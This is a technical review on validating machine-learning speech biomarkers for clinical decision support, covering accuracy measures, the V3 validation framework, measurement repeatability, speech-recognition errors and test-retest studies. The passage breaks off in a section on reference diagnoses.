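# Validating Machine-Learning Speech Biomarkers for Clinical Decision Support

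## What a speech biomarker is and what validation means

A speech biomarker is a measurement that software computes from a recording of someone talking and that researchers or clinicians use as a sign of disease. A simple example is the number of pauses in a minute of speech. Researchers have proposed speech biomarkers for Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, depression and many other conditions. A recording is cheap and takes a few minutes, and a patient can make one at home. Validating a speech biomarker means gathering evidence that it is good enough for a stated purpose.

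Usage of the word "biomarker" varies. In 2026, 24 experts published agreed definitions for the field, announced in the Luxembourg Institute of Health's *Predicting disease through voice recordings and AI* (2026). Neuroscience News' *Teaching AI to "Listen" for Disease* explains that, under these definitions, any number computed from a voice is a "vocal measure", and it becomes a "vocal biomarker" only after clinical validation has tied it to a particular disease or bodily state. By that standard, most speech biomarkers in the research literature are still candidates.

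### From recording to flag

Suppose a 74-year-old woman tells her family doctor that she has trouble finding words. A nurse hands her a tablet showing a drawing of a busy kitchen and asks her to describe everything she sees. The tablet records her talking for about a minute, and software then computes features from the recording, each of which is a single number. Some features come directly from the sound, such as the share of the minute she is silent or how much her pitch varies. Others require a transcript, which automatic speech recognition (ASR) software produces from the recording. These include how many different words she uses and how often she says "thing" instead of a more specific noun.

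A classifier then combines the features into a score. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where each x is a feature and each b is a weight that the developers estimated from recordings of people whose diagnosis they already knew. Say her score is 0.62. The developers have set a threshold of 0.50, so the screen shows a flag for possible cognitive impairment. The doctor reads the flag alongside her history, her medicines and a short memory test, and decides whether to refer her to a memory clinic.

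Every step after the first relies only on the woman's recording. If a fan in the room masks the quiet ends of her words, the software measures longer pauses, the score rises, and the doctor sees the same flag that a real word-finding problem would produce.

The speaking task also matters. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies of mental health and speech. In one study, speech recorded while participants described a picture predicted loneliness, but free storytelling by the same participants did not. A feature that works when a patient describes a picture may therefore fail when the same patient speaks freely.

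### Why disease changes speech

To speak, a person forms an idea, finds words and grammar for it, and then moves the muscles of breathing, voice and mouth. Berisha and Liss (2024), in *Responsible development of clinical speech AI*, sort diseases by where in this sequence they act. Parkinson's disease acts at the last stage, damaging a brain circuit that controls the size of movements. The speech muscles then move too little, so the voice becomes quiet, breathy and monotonous, and consonants blur. Alzheimer's disease acts mainly on the choice of words, so patients pause more and use general vocabulary and simple sentences. Depression acts earlier still, on mood and thought, and can slow speech and flatten its intonation.

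The further upstream a disease acts, the more other things can produce the same change in speech. Tiredness and anxiety also alter how people talk, so Berisha and Liss think speech alone is unlikely ever to diagnose depression with high accuracy. In the 56 depression studies they reviewed, Uy and colleagues found that depressed speakers were generally slower and quieter, with longer pauses, though not in every study. These features can also be common in people without depression, and a diagnostic tool has to account for that.

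### Hand-designed and learned features

Developers traditionally decided in advance what to measure, such as speaking rate or jitter (small irregularities in the timing of vocal-fold vibration). Many now use a neural network trained on large amounts of ordinary speech, such as wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper. The network converts short slices of audio into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the developers train their classifier on those lists without having chosen what each number represents. *Applications of speech analysis in diseases' assessment, prediction and diagnosis* (2026), a review of 124 studies published from 2015 to 2025, describes a steady move from hand-designed features toward such networks.

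Networks trained on general speech appeal to developers of clinical tools largely because clinical data are scarce and these networks provide a head start. Berisha and Liss point out that developers of speech recognition can train on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, while the largest samples in the dementia meta-analyses they cite run to tens or hundreds of minutes. But the networks' embeddings also carry other information that distinguishes one speaker from another. Uy and colleagues describe a study by Vilenchik and colleagues in which most of the variation in the speech embeddings reflected the speakers' sex and identity rather than depression.

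Hand-designed features can also be hard to interpret. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 37 used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Engineers devised these compact mathematical summaries of the sound spectrum, and clinicians cannot hear them. Ease of interpretation does not predict performance. One study in the review separated depressed speakers better with technical measures of the voice source than with pitch and speaking rate. Another replicated the link between depression severity and two plain features, speaking rate and loudness, across several languages and countries.

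### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose the doctor's practice tries the tool on 1,000 patients, then gives each a full specialist assessment, which finds that 100 have the condition. That assessment is the reference standard, the diagnosis used to judge whether the tool's output is right or wrong.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |

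Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A doctor with a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 80 of 170, or about 47%, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The positive predictive value falls as the condition gets rarer among the people tested.

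All of these figures change when the developers move the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and the AUC is the fraction ranked correctly, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

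Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but it would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. With a well-calibrated tool, about 30 of every 100 people who receive a risk of 30% have the condition. A doctor who reads the woman's 0.62 as a 62% risk is assuming that the tool is well calibrated, which a high AUC does not show.

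Any of these numbers can come from either internal or external validation. In internal validation, developers test the model on held-out data from the dataset they used to build it. A common method is cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate. In external validation, researchers test the finished model, unchanged, on people from a different place, time, language or clinical setting. Held-out data share the training data's recording conditions, population and labeling procedure, so, as Uy and colleagues stress, a good internal result does not establish that the model will work anywhere else.

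### The V3 framework

An accuracy figure describes only the last step in the process that turns a voice recording into a clinical flag. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues proposed evaluating sensor-based health tools stage by stage in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (2020). Robin and colleagues described what each stage involves for speech in *Evaluation of Speech-Based Digital Biomarkers* (2020).

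Verification checks that the hardware and its software capture the signal correctly. Engineers do it at the bench, before any patient takes part, and they set the pass mark in advance. For speech, *Master protocols in vocal biomarker development to reduce variability* suggests testing microphones in quiet and noisy conditions and at different distances from the mouth.

Analytical validation tests whether the algorithm measures the speech property it is meant to measure. If the tool reports total pause time, researchers can compare its figure with the total from pauses that trained listeners mark by hand. They also check that the figure stays nearly the same when a patient whose condition has not changed repeats the task.

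Clinical validation tests whether pause time, or the score that includes it, identifies or tracks cognitive impairment in the patients the tool is meant for. Goldsack and colleagues warn that using one dataset for both analytical and clinical validation risks overestimating the value of the result.

An example from Goldsack and colleagues shows why the early stages matter. A smartphone test used the rhythm of a person's tapping to detect dementia. On an older phone running a newer operating system, the touchscreen responded with delays, so the phone recorded irregular taps and the test could classify a healthy person as having dementia. Accuracy figures from patients who all used the same new phone would not have revealed the fault. Speech tests could have a similar problem, because phones and calling software process sound in different ways.

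Analytical validation is hardest for learned features. Berisha and Liss observe that embeddings have no known relation to speaking rate, vocal-fold movement or anything else a listener could check. The framework from Goldsack and colleagues does not rule such features out, but they hold that a measurement with no reference standard needs more evidence of clinical validity and usefulness. A developer who uses learned features instead of checkable ones such as pauses and pitch therefore needs more evidence from patients, above all external validation.

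The original framework did not cover whether people can operate the tool. *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability* (Bakker, Barge and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth component, usability validation. It cites a Parkinson's study in which half the participants had no tremor classification data because accidental changes to device permissions had stopped their smartwatches from transferring it. Usability validation begins with a written description of who will use the tool, where and how, followed by an analysis of the mistakes those users could make. A patient describing the kitchen drawing might hold the tablet too far away, or her husband might supply the word she is looking for, which would remove the sign the tool measures.

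A tool has what Goldsack and colleagues call clinical utility if using it leaves patients better off or doctors better informed. They treat this as a requirement separate from the three original stages. A classifier could detect impairment accurately without changing any decision, if the doctor would have referred the same patients anyway.

### How far speech measures have come

In 2020 Robin and colleagues found no speech measure that researchers had evaluated comprehensively across all three V3 stages. The Digital Medicine Society, a professional body for digital health measurement, lists this finding and a second one, that the features varied so widely between studies that the field had no standard set.

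Some developers have since reported results under all three headings. *Validation of the remote automated ki:e speech biomarker* (2022) did so for a speech score of cognitive decline in two languages. The score separated people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from those without, and it tracked decline over time. However, the "verification" showed only that the software could reliably extract the score. The "analytical validation" was a strong correlation with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. This shows that the score relates to cognition, but not whether the software measured the underlying speech properties correctly. In *An automatic measure for speech intelligibility in dysarthrias*, which concerns neurological speech disorders, verification meant comparing results from Google's and Amazon's speech recognition.

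*Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics* describes a measure of how precisely a person articulates, and its validation fits the framework more closely. The developers bench-tested the recording hardware, then compared the measure with ratings by several speech-language pathologists and found a correlation of 0.9. The comparison is informative because the ratings and the measure concern the same property of speech, though measuring that property is a much narrower achievement than making a diagnosis.

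Recent reviews suggest that testing on independent samples remains unusual. Uy and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2026 and included 68 studies. Sixty relied on cross-validation or similar resampling within one dataset, three more used a held-out part of the same collection, and two tested on an independent sample. The median study had 104 participants. Controlled tasks such as reading aloud were used in 54 studies, and only three studies captured speech passively in daily life. The search did not cover databases that index only engineering work, so it may have missed some technical studies, though probably not enough to change the finding that independent testing is rare.

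*Clinical Decision Support Using Speech Signal Analysis* (De Silva, Madanian and colleagues, 2025) found 389 studies from 2010 to 2022 and closely examined 72 of them, all on neurological disorders. It describes the evaluations as mainly analytical. In contrast, *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, which covers digital tools of every kind, found that 69% of the evidence reported clinical validation and 34% analytical validation, while just three papers reported verification. The two reviews cover different material, but part of the difference is probably in how they label evidence. Reviewers can classify a model's accuracy at telling patients from healthy volunteers as either a test of the algorithm or clinical evidence.

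More optimistic accounts use the idea of validity just as loosely. *Listening to the Mind*, a review of vocal biomarkers in digital health, states that several studies have already confirmed the clinical validity of speech analysis for Alzheimer's disease, depression and Parkinson's disease, but then names limited generalizability as the main obstacle to clinical use. Both statements can be true only if clinical validity means success in a study's own sample. A doctor choosing a tool also needs evidence that it will work for her own patients.

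### Why validation belongs to an intended use

Goldsack and colleagues note that marketing material for digital health tools often contains the phrase "clinically validated", whose meaning is unclear. The phrase is incomplete without an intended use, which specifies the patients, user, setting and decision. The same trained classifier can be adequate for one use and worthless for another. US regulators also start from the manufacturer's claims for a product rather than from the software's capabilities.

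In primary care screening, the use in the example of the 74-year-old woman, most of the people tested will be well, and those who are ill will often have mild disease. Goldsack and colleagues associate screening with high sensitivity, because a patient whose illness is missed goes home without further tests, but false alarms also matter when the large majority of people tested are healthy. A validation study for this use has to enroll patients as they arrive, because comparing obvious cases with healthy volunteers makes the task easier than it will be in practice. In the study by Vilenchik and colleagues, a voice model improved only modestly on a baseline guess in an unselected clinical sample, but its accuracy rose substantially when the researchers kept only the people at the two extremes of a distress scale.

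A specialist choosing between diagnoses needs to tell Parkinson's disease from disorders that resemble it, or depression from bipolar disorder. She rarely needs to know whether the patient differs from a healthy person, since the referral has usually settled that. Yet researchers usually compare patients with healthy controls, which provides almost no evidence for distinguishing between similar disorders. Of the 40 Parkinson's studies that De Silva and colleagues examined, 28 set out to separate patients from healthy speakers and four addressed similar-looking diseases. Performance on one comparison does not carry over to another. Uy and colleagues cite work in which voice features distinguished depression from schizophrenia but did poorly at separating depression from bipolar disorder between episodes.

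Monitoring a patient with a known diagnosis requires repeated recordings. The measurement has to change when the disease changes and otherwise remain stable. Differences between people matter less because each patient is compared with her own earlier recordings, so a feature that is useless for screening can work well here. Hartnagel and colleagues, whose study Uy and colleagues summarize, found that models tailored to individual patients tracked the severity of depression better than models applied to new people, which performed close to chance. In a randomized trial in the same review, pauses and speech timing tracked patients' response to treatment. For Parkinson's disease, Berisha and Liss suggest using such tracking to adjust drug doses. Supporting that use would require evidence that changes in speech follow changes in medication, which comparisons of patients with healthy volunteers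 cannot provide.

How much validation a developer must repeat for a new use is partly a matter of judgment. The Digital Medicine Society's *Your validation strategy* advises that once the other components are in place, a new setting or population often requires only a targeted clinical validation. Goldsack and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that new populations may require fresh analytical validation as well. They give the example of a step counter built on data from college athletes, which is unlikely to count correctly for someone with a gait disorder. Speech tools particularly warrant this caution because a new language or accent changes the errors that speech recognition makes, and so changes the features the classifier receives.

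## Recording and feature extraction: is the measurement repeatable?

A classifier's input can change even when the patient's language, accent and health stay the same. If the 74-year-old woman described the kitchen drawing again a week later, she would choose slightly different words and pause in different places. The tablet might be further from her mouth, and the software might mistranscribe a different word. If her score were 0.47 instead of 0.62, she would no longer be flagged. A doctor with a single recording cannot tell how much these differences affected the score, so the developers have to measure their effect beforehand.

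### How to express measurement error

In a test-retest study, researchers record the same people on two or more occasions, close enough together that their health has not changed. The values vary in two ways. People differ from one another, which is the variation a classifier relies on. Each person's own values also differ from one recording to the next, and this counts as measurement error whatever its cause. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-person variance divided by the total variance:

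ICC = SD²(between) / [SD²(between) + SD²(within)]

where SD is the standard deviation. With an ICC of 1, each person gets the same value every time. With an ICC of 0, the recordings do not distinguish one person from another at all. Researchers often call values of 0.75 or more good and values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate.

Suppose a pause feature has a between-person SD of 10 points and a within-person SD of 8. Its ICC is 100 / (100 + 64), or 0.61. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical error of one recording in the feature's own units, here 8 points. When a doctor compares two recordings, both contain error, so the SD of the difference is √2 × 8, or about 11.3. The minimal detectable change (MDC) is the difference that error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

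MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

In the example it is about 22 points. A patient whose value rises by 15 points between visits may not have changed at all.

Measurement error also limits how well the feature can separate groups. Suppose the disease raises the true value by 10 points on average. If the values follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

AUC = Φ(group difference / (√2 × total SD))

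where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Perfect measurement would leave a total SD of 10 and give an AUC of 0.76. The error raises the total SD to √164, or 12.8, and the AUC falls to 0.71. A more sophisticated classifier cannot get the difference back from that one feature. The effect on individuals is larger. Someone whose true value lies 5 points above the threshold would fall below it in about 27% of recordings.

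Averaging several recordings reduces the error, because the within-person variance shrinks in proportion to their number:

| Recordings averaged | ICC | SEM | MDC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 8.0 | 22 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 5.7 | 16 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 4.0 | 11 | 0.74 |
| Perfect measurement | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |

These gains depend on the errors being independent. If the patient's phone distorts her voice the same way every day, averaging won't remove the distortion.

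An ICC also depends on who took part. If the same pause feature were tested in a more varied group, with a between-person SD of 20, the ICC would rise to 0.86 even though the recordings were no more accurate. The SEM would still be 8, which makes it more useful to a doctor. The type of ICC also matters. A consistency ICC ignores any shift that affects everyone equally, such as a five-point rise on the second visit due to practice, while an agreement ICC counts the shift as error. A tool with a fixed threshold needs the agreement version, since a five-point shift changes who gets flagged.

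### From the microphone to the separated voice

Microphones pick up some frequencies better than others, and which ones depends on the microphone model. Many phones and tablets also adjust the recording level automatically, which evens out loud and quiet passages and can hide the weak voice typical of Parkinson's disease. In open space, each doubling of the distance from the mouth lowers the speech level by about 6 decibels, while the room noise stays the same. These effects distort loudness features most and timing features least, as long as the speech remains well above the noise.

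Software then usually compresses the sound. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". It also removes the lowest component of most voices, so the analysis software has to infer pitch from the higher ones. Internet calls usually carry a wider range but can lose packets of data, leaving gaps that a pause detector may count as pauses. Many calling apps suppress background noise and may cut off soft speech with it.

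A study that mixes recording methods has to separate their effects from those of the disease. In *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*, König, Tröger and colleagues (2026) applied the SB-C, the ki:e speech score of cognitive decline, to 736 people in five European cohorts. Four cohorts took the test by telephone, and the fifth, in Sweden, used an app in a clinic. The researchers tuned the speech recognition for each language and normalized the scores within each language group. Normalizing removes average differences caused by equipment or language, but it also removes any real difference in average cognition between the Swedish group and the others.

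Background noise can raise or lower a feature's measured value. A pause detector with a fixed loudness threshold treats a humming fan as speech and finds too few pauses, while one that adapts to the noise can find too many. Noise also makes the waveform look less regular, which raises jitter and similar measures of a rough voice. If patients and healthy volunteers record in different rooms, a classifier can use the background noise to distinguish the two groups.

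König and colleagues ran automatic checks for signal quality and task completion, but acknowledge that remote testing limits control over the surroundings. They excluded participants with incomplete or unusable speech data. This is normal when analyzing an association, but it can make a tool look more dependable than it is, because patients whose recordings fail in a clinic still need an answer.

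Most clinical recordings contain a second voice, such as a nurse's, so the software has to identify who is speaking when, a step called speaker separation, or diarization. If it attributes the nurse's words to the patient, it adds fluent, specific vocabulary that the patient did not produce. If it places the boundary between two turns too early or too late, it counts the nurse's thinking time as the patient's pause. Patients with more severe impairment usually need more prompting, which creates more opportunities for these errors.

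### Errors in speech recognition

Developers usually summarize ASR quality as the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number spoken. The error rate weights every error equally, although some matter far more than others for a diagnosis. Suppose the woman says, "The water is, um, the water is running over." A recognizer that outputs "the water is running over" has deleted four of nine words, for an error rate of 44%. The transcript reads well, but it omits the hesitation and the repetition, both possible signs of word-finding trouble. In another sentence, the recognizer might output "thing" where she said "sink". That single error replaces a specific noun with the kind of vague word that the classifier counts against her.

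Speech recognition errors can also make speech look healthier. Suppose a patient uses 60 different words in a 100-word description. If the recognizer replaces ten of her repeated words with ten new ones, the count of different words rises to 70 and her vocabulary looks richer. Some recognizers also output words during silence, which would most affect patients with long pauses.

Even simple word counts by software need to be checked against human counts. *Validation of an automated speech analysis of cognitive tasks* compared the two in 94 people from a memory clinic in Maastricht, who took word-list and word-naming tests by telephone. The ICC between software and human was 0.89 for immediate recall of the list, 0.94 for delayed recall and 0.93 for naming words in a category. But the 95% confidence interval for immediate recall ran from 0.09 to 0.97, and random errors in 94 people would normally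 give a much narrower interval. The most likely explanation is that the software consistently counted fewer or more words than the human. This would preserve the ranking of patients, but a cutoff based on human counts would no longer be correct.

Systematic errors do the most harm when they differ between groups. Speech recognizers generally make more mistakes with accents and dialects that were rare in their training data. Suppose a test flags anyone who names fewer than 15 animals in a minute, and a healthy man names 18. If the recognizer misses 5% of his words, it counts about 17 and he passes, but if it misses 20% because of his accent, it counts about 14 and he is flagged. Repeating the test does not help, because the recognizer undercounts him each time. An overall error rate can hide this problem. If 90% of speakers have an error rate of 5% and the rest have 20%, the average is only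 6.5%.

Disease severity can have a similar effect, since slurred or halting speech is harder to recognize. When the recognizer misses more of the patients' words than of the healthy speakers', the gap between the two groups' animal counts widens and the test looks more accurate. The test is then partly measuring how clearly people speak, and it will also flag someone with unclear speech and a normal memory. For vocabulary features, substitution errors can instead make the groups look more alike. Better transcripts can therefore raise or lower a classifier's accuracy.

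*Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (Samanta, March 2026) tests how much the choice of speech recognizer matters. The study used 166 recordings of people describing a picture, 87 of them from people with Alzheimer's disease. Two versions of the Whisper recognizer, "base" and the larger "small", transcribed every recording. Each transcript was converted to word and word-pair frequencies, excluding very common words such as "the". Two simple classifiers were then trained to separate the groups, using five-fold cross-validation repeated five times. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

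| Classifier | Whisper base | Whisper small | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.027 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.050 |

The larger recognizer did better than the smaller one with both classifiers. Samanta reports both differences as statistically significant (p = 0.022 and p = 0.0007) and concludes that transcript quality mattered more than the choice of classifier. These p-values overstate the evidence because the test treats the 25 cross-validation results as independent, although they all come from reshuffling the same 166 recordings. A common correction for this overlap would reduce the t statistics from 2.4 and 3.9 to about 0.9 and 1.4, which chance could easily produce. Both classifiers are also simple linear models, so the comparison gives little evidence about more complex ones. Samanta also did not measure how many errors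 each recognizer made.

The weaker recognizer also preserved most of the diagnostic accuracy. Many transcription errors have little effect on word frequencies, since if a patient never mentions the overflowing sink, almost any transcript will lack "sink" and "overflowing". Errors would affect a count of hesitations much more. Satisfactory diagnostic accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the transcripts are correct, and a developer who reports a particular language feature to doctors has to check that feature directly.

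The words that counted toward Alzheimer's disease in the benchmark included "going", "okay", "happening", "tell" and "picture". Samanta interprets them as signs of vagueness and hesitation. But an examiner would use much the same words when asking someone to tell her what is going on in the picture, and the method Samanta describes has no step for separating speakers. The classifier may partly have detected how often the examiner had to prompt.

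### Errors in calculating the features

Feature extraction can add error even when the recording and the transcript are perfect. One program may count every silence longer than 150 milliseconds as a pause and another only those longer than 250, so they report different pause times for the same recording. Pitch trackers sometimes report a pitch an octave too high or too low. Some programs also require a person to choose which part of the recording to analyze.

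*Reproducibility of the Cepstral Spectral Index of Dysphonia in Tracheoesophageal Speech* measured how much the operator affects this index of voice quality in people who speak through a valve after losing the larynx. When the same operator repeated the measurement on connected speech, the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) were between 0.987 and 0.998 and the standard error of measurement (SEM) was at most 2.9 units. For a sustained vowel, the ICC was 0.75 and the SEM was 7.6 units, which corresponds to a minimal detectable change of about 21 units. With single measurements, a change of 15 units would therefore be larger than measurement error is likely to produce in connected speech, but measurement error could explain it in a sustained vowel.

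The same study shows that human listeners can be an unreliable reference for analytical validation. When different raters scored communication on a visual scale, their ICC was only 0.25, and averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.50. Even a perfect algorithm could not agree closely with one such rater. Developers who compare software with listeners therefore need several listeners and should report how well the listeners agreed.

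### What test-retest studies have found

*Repeatability of Commonly Used Speech and Language Features for Clinical Applications* (Stegmann et al., 2020) reports the most sobering results. The study used freely available software to compute features for healthy people, people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively paralyzes the muscles, and people with suspected frontotemporal dementia, all followed over time. Across three sets of tasks, the median ICC ranged from 0.02 to 0.55, and the median within-person variation ranged from 29% to 79% of a feature's average value. By the formula above, a true group difference that would give an AUC of 0.76 with perfect measurement gives 0.70 at an ICC of 0.55 and 0.54 at an ICC of 0.02. Stegmann and colleagues published the figures for every feature so that developers could account for repeatability when building a model.

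The commercial SB-C does much better on repeatability, although evidence of this took some time to appear. *Validation of the Remote Automated ki:e Speech Biomarker for Cognition* used Dutch recordings from 69 people with subjective complaints, 52 with mild cognitive impairment and 13 with dementia, and recordings from 25 healthy Scottish volunteers. Its check of feature extraction and its correlations with cognitive scales do not show how much the score varies when someone whose cognition is stable repeats the test.

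Tröger, Schwed and colleagues at ki:elements, the company that developed the score, had 70 healthy adults take three parallel versions of the test online, a week apart (*Exploring a Burst Design to Improve Psychometric Properties*, conference poster). For a single test, the ICC was 0.81, the SEM 0.30 and the MDC about 0.80 on the score's standardized scale. Those figures imply an SD of about 0.7 among the participants, so an individual's score would have to change by more than one SD before anyone could be confident that the change was real. When the researchers averaged two neighboring tests and compared the result with the third, the MDC fell to 0.62 or 0.55, depending on which pair they averaged.

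These figures are respectable for a remote test, but the participants' average age was 46 and none was a patient. The tool is for people with possible cognitive decline, whose performance may vary more from week to week. The score also combines 70 features from two structured tasks, learning a word list and naming animals, which neuropsychologists used long before automatic speech analysis. Some of the score's repeatability probably comes from those tasks and from pooling many features, so that repeatability does not carry over to a minute of free description.

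Repeatability depends on the type of feature. In *What is the retest reliability of computationally extractable speech and language markers?*, participants recruited online completed free speech, picture description and cartoon description tasks on four occasions. Features of sound and intonation were highly repeatable. Measures of meaning, grammatical complexity and the amount of speech were not, even when people described the same picture again. Mood and physical state explained very little of the variation, which apparently arose because people said different things each time. This is a problem for dementia tools, because Alzheimer's disease mainly affects word choice.

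*Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons* reports somewhat better repeatability. Sixteen word-based features correlated at about 0.65 on average between one picture description and another, though the correlations varied widely from feature to feature. The average was almost the same in people with mild cognitive impairment (0.66) and without it (0.64), so impairment did not seem to make these measurements less stable.

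Repeated testing at home can compensate for some of the noise. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, participants recorded themselves over five days and again two to three weeks later, completing 91.6% of the scheduled tasks. ICCs ranged from −0.06 (effectively zero) to 0.97, depending on the feature, the task and the number of recordings averaged. Pitch was the only one of 11 features to reach 0.75 with a single recording. With two recordings, five features reached 0.75 when each recording used a different picture, three when both used the same picture, and one when participants responded to a journal prompt.

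Pitch ranked first, which shows why a high ICC is not sufficient. Pitch differs greatly between men and women and depends on vocal fold size, so it distinguishes people very reliably without revealing anything about their memory. A feature must be repeatable to be useful, but many repeatable features measure something irrelevant.

Daily testing also introduces practice effects. In *Examining the stability of dementia‐relevant speech measures*, Robin, van den Berg and colleagues (2025) asked 50 cognitively unimpaired Dutch speakers to describe two pictures a day for five days, one that stayed the same and one that changed. Cambridge Cognition, where several of the researchers work, reports in its summary *How Picture Description Tasks Can Help Track Cognitive Health Remotely* that most of the selected measures had acceptable repeatability with either kind of picture. But participants used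 more words and described more objects over the first few days. A similar rise in a monitored patient could hide a real decline.

The time of day can also matter. In *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples*, by Pierce and colleagues, 45 healthy women recorded themselves three times a day for a week with a head-mounted microphone. Their voice features changed significantly within a day, with worse values in the morning, but not across the week. A clinic can reduce this error at no cost by recording a patient at about the same hour on each visit.

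Results are better in ALS, because speech slows noticeably as the disease advances. *Digital Remote Assessment of Motor and Speech Changes in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reported an ICC of 0.97 for speaking rate among patients. Articulation rate had an ICC of 0.91 among patients and 0.86 among healthy participants, for whom it was the most repeatable speech feature. The higher ICCs among patients do not necessarily mean that the software measured their speech more precisely, since patients at different stages of ALS differ more from one another than healthy people do.

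Companies can release a tool without publishing any of this. Berisha and Liss cite the StressWaves Test, a tool that estimates stress from the voice, which Cigna released to the public after only internal evaluation. Independent researchers later found that its results had poor test-retest reliability and agreed poorly with established stress questionnaires. Studies labeled "analytical validation" may not establish repeatability either. *Large-Scale Analytical Validation of Voice-Derived Digital Biomarkers Using Automated Speech Elicitation* relies on the AUCs of 46 voice biomarkers, which average 0.90, but AUCs do not measure whether the same person would get the same score the next day.

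### Interpretable measures or learned representations

Developers can run a test-retest study on any number computed from a recording, including a neural network's embeddings. But they cannot check an embedding against a listener's judgment, which is partly why Berisha and Liss want high-stakes tools to rely on a small set of interpretable measures, each validated on its own. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Berisha and Liss coauthored, makes the same case by distinguishing "features", which developers select because they improve a model's accuracy, from "measures", which developers have tied to a clinical property of speech.

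If average pause time jumps after a phone update, an engineer can listen to a few recordings, find the gaps and correct the fault. A shift in an embedding doesn't show the engineer what to listen for. A validated measure can also be used in more than one tool, and a doctor can compare it with what she hears in the consultation. Berisha and Liss cite measures their own group has developed, including measures of excessive nasality, coherence in schizophrenia and how relevant a dementia patient's words are to the task. They also concede that most of the speech properties clinicians care about have no standard definition that software could implement, so a complete set of such measures does not yet exist.

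That gap is the first argument for learned representations. A network can pick up patterns that nobody has named, and one that works directly on audio avoids transcription errors. The medians that Stegmann and colleagues reported also give little reason to trust hand-designed features. Learned features can be more stable in combination. In the online retest study, individual measures of meaning were unstable, but a cluster of features from BERT, a neural network that converts text into embeddings, had a combined ICC of 0.76. Interpretable features can still mislead, as with Samanta's word list, to which the examiner may have contributed. Berisha and Liss themselves expect data-driven methods to become more useful as clinical datasets grow.

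The disagreement is largely about what evidence is sufficient while datasets are small. A supporter of learned representations can argue that a stable, accurate final score is enough, regardless of how the network computes it. However, embeddings also reflect the speaker's identity, so a score built on them could be very stable without measuring the disease. Retest results are therefore less reassuring for learned features than for pause time, and a developer also needs to show that the score is consistent across phones and changes with the patient's condition. Berisha and Liss mention a compromise in which a larger model must pass its information through a layer of validated measures. Doctors could then inspect those measures, but the model would lose any information they do not capture.

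### A minimum set of tests

An extraction pipeline, meaning all the software between the microphone and the classifier, needs at least the following tests before anyone relies on its output. Developers should set the acceptable error for each test in advance.

1. Play the same recorded speech through a loudspeaker into every supported device, at several distances and noise levels and through each type of call or compression. Because the speech is identical every time, any difference in the features comes from the equipment or the room.
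2. Compare the software with people on recordings from the intended patients: its speaker labels and transcripts with hand-corrected ones, and its pauses with pauses that several listeners have marked. Report the average error as well as the correlation, separately for each main accent, dialect, language and level of severity. The error in each feature matters more than the word error rate.
3. Record patients whose condition is stable at least twice, a week or two apart, under the conditions of ordinary use. Report the agreement ICC with its confidence interval, the SEM and the MDC, and also how many patients gained or lost a flag. Count the recordings that failed.
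4. Run identical audio files through the pipeline more than once. Some recognizers use random sampling and can produce a different transcript each time, which adds error that no patient or microphone caused.

The developers also need to keep a fixed set of these recordings and run them through the system again whenever a component changes, whether that is the recognizer, the noise suppression, the pitch tracker or the phone's operating system. This is necessary because the classifier learned its weights from the old component's output. Samanta's benchmark trained each classifier afresh on transcripts from the recognizer it would use. If a clinic's supplier replaces the recognizer without retraining the classifier, even a more accurate recognizer could shift the features and move patients across the threshold. If the old and new versions differ by more than the limit set in advance, the developers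 have to repeat the comparison with human listeners and the retest study, and they have to check the threshold on patients before the new version produces any flags.

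## The reference diagnosis: what the classifier is judged against

In the example of 1,000 patients in a doctor's practice, the specialist assessment was always right. Real assessments are sometimes wrong, and different kinds of assessment measure different things. The choice of reference standard therefore affects both what a classifier learns and how accurate it appears.

### What each reference standard measures

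| Reference standard | What a classifier trained on it learns to predict | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9 (nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire) | How people rate their own symptoms | Physical illness can raise the score, and some people play symptoms down |
| Structured interview, such as the SCID-5 (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5) | Whether a clinician decides that the reported symptoms meet the diagnostic criteria | Answers vary from day to day and depend on what the patient discloses |
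| Specialist consensus | What experts conclude from the history, tests and scans | Experts disagree about mild cases |
| Biological test, such as amyloid imaging | Whether one disease process is present | People with a positive result may have no symptoms |

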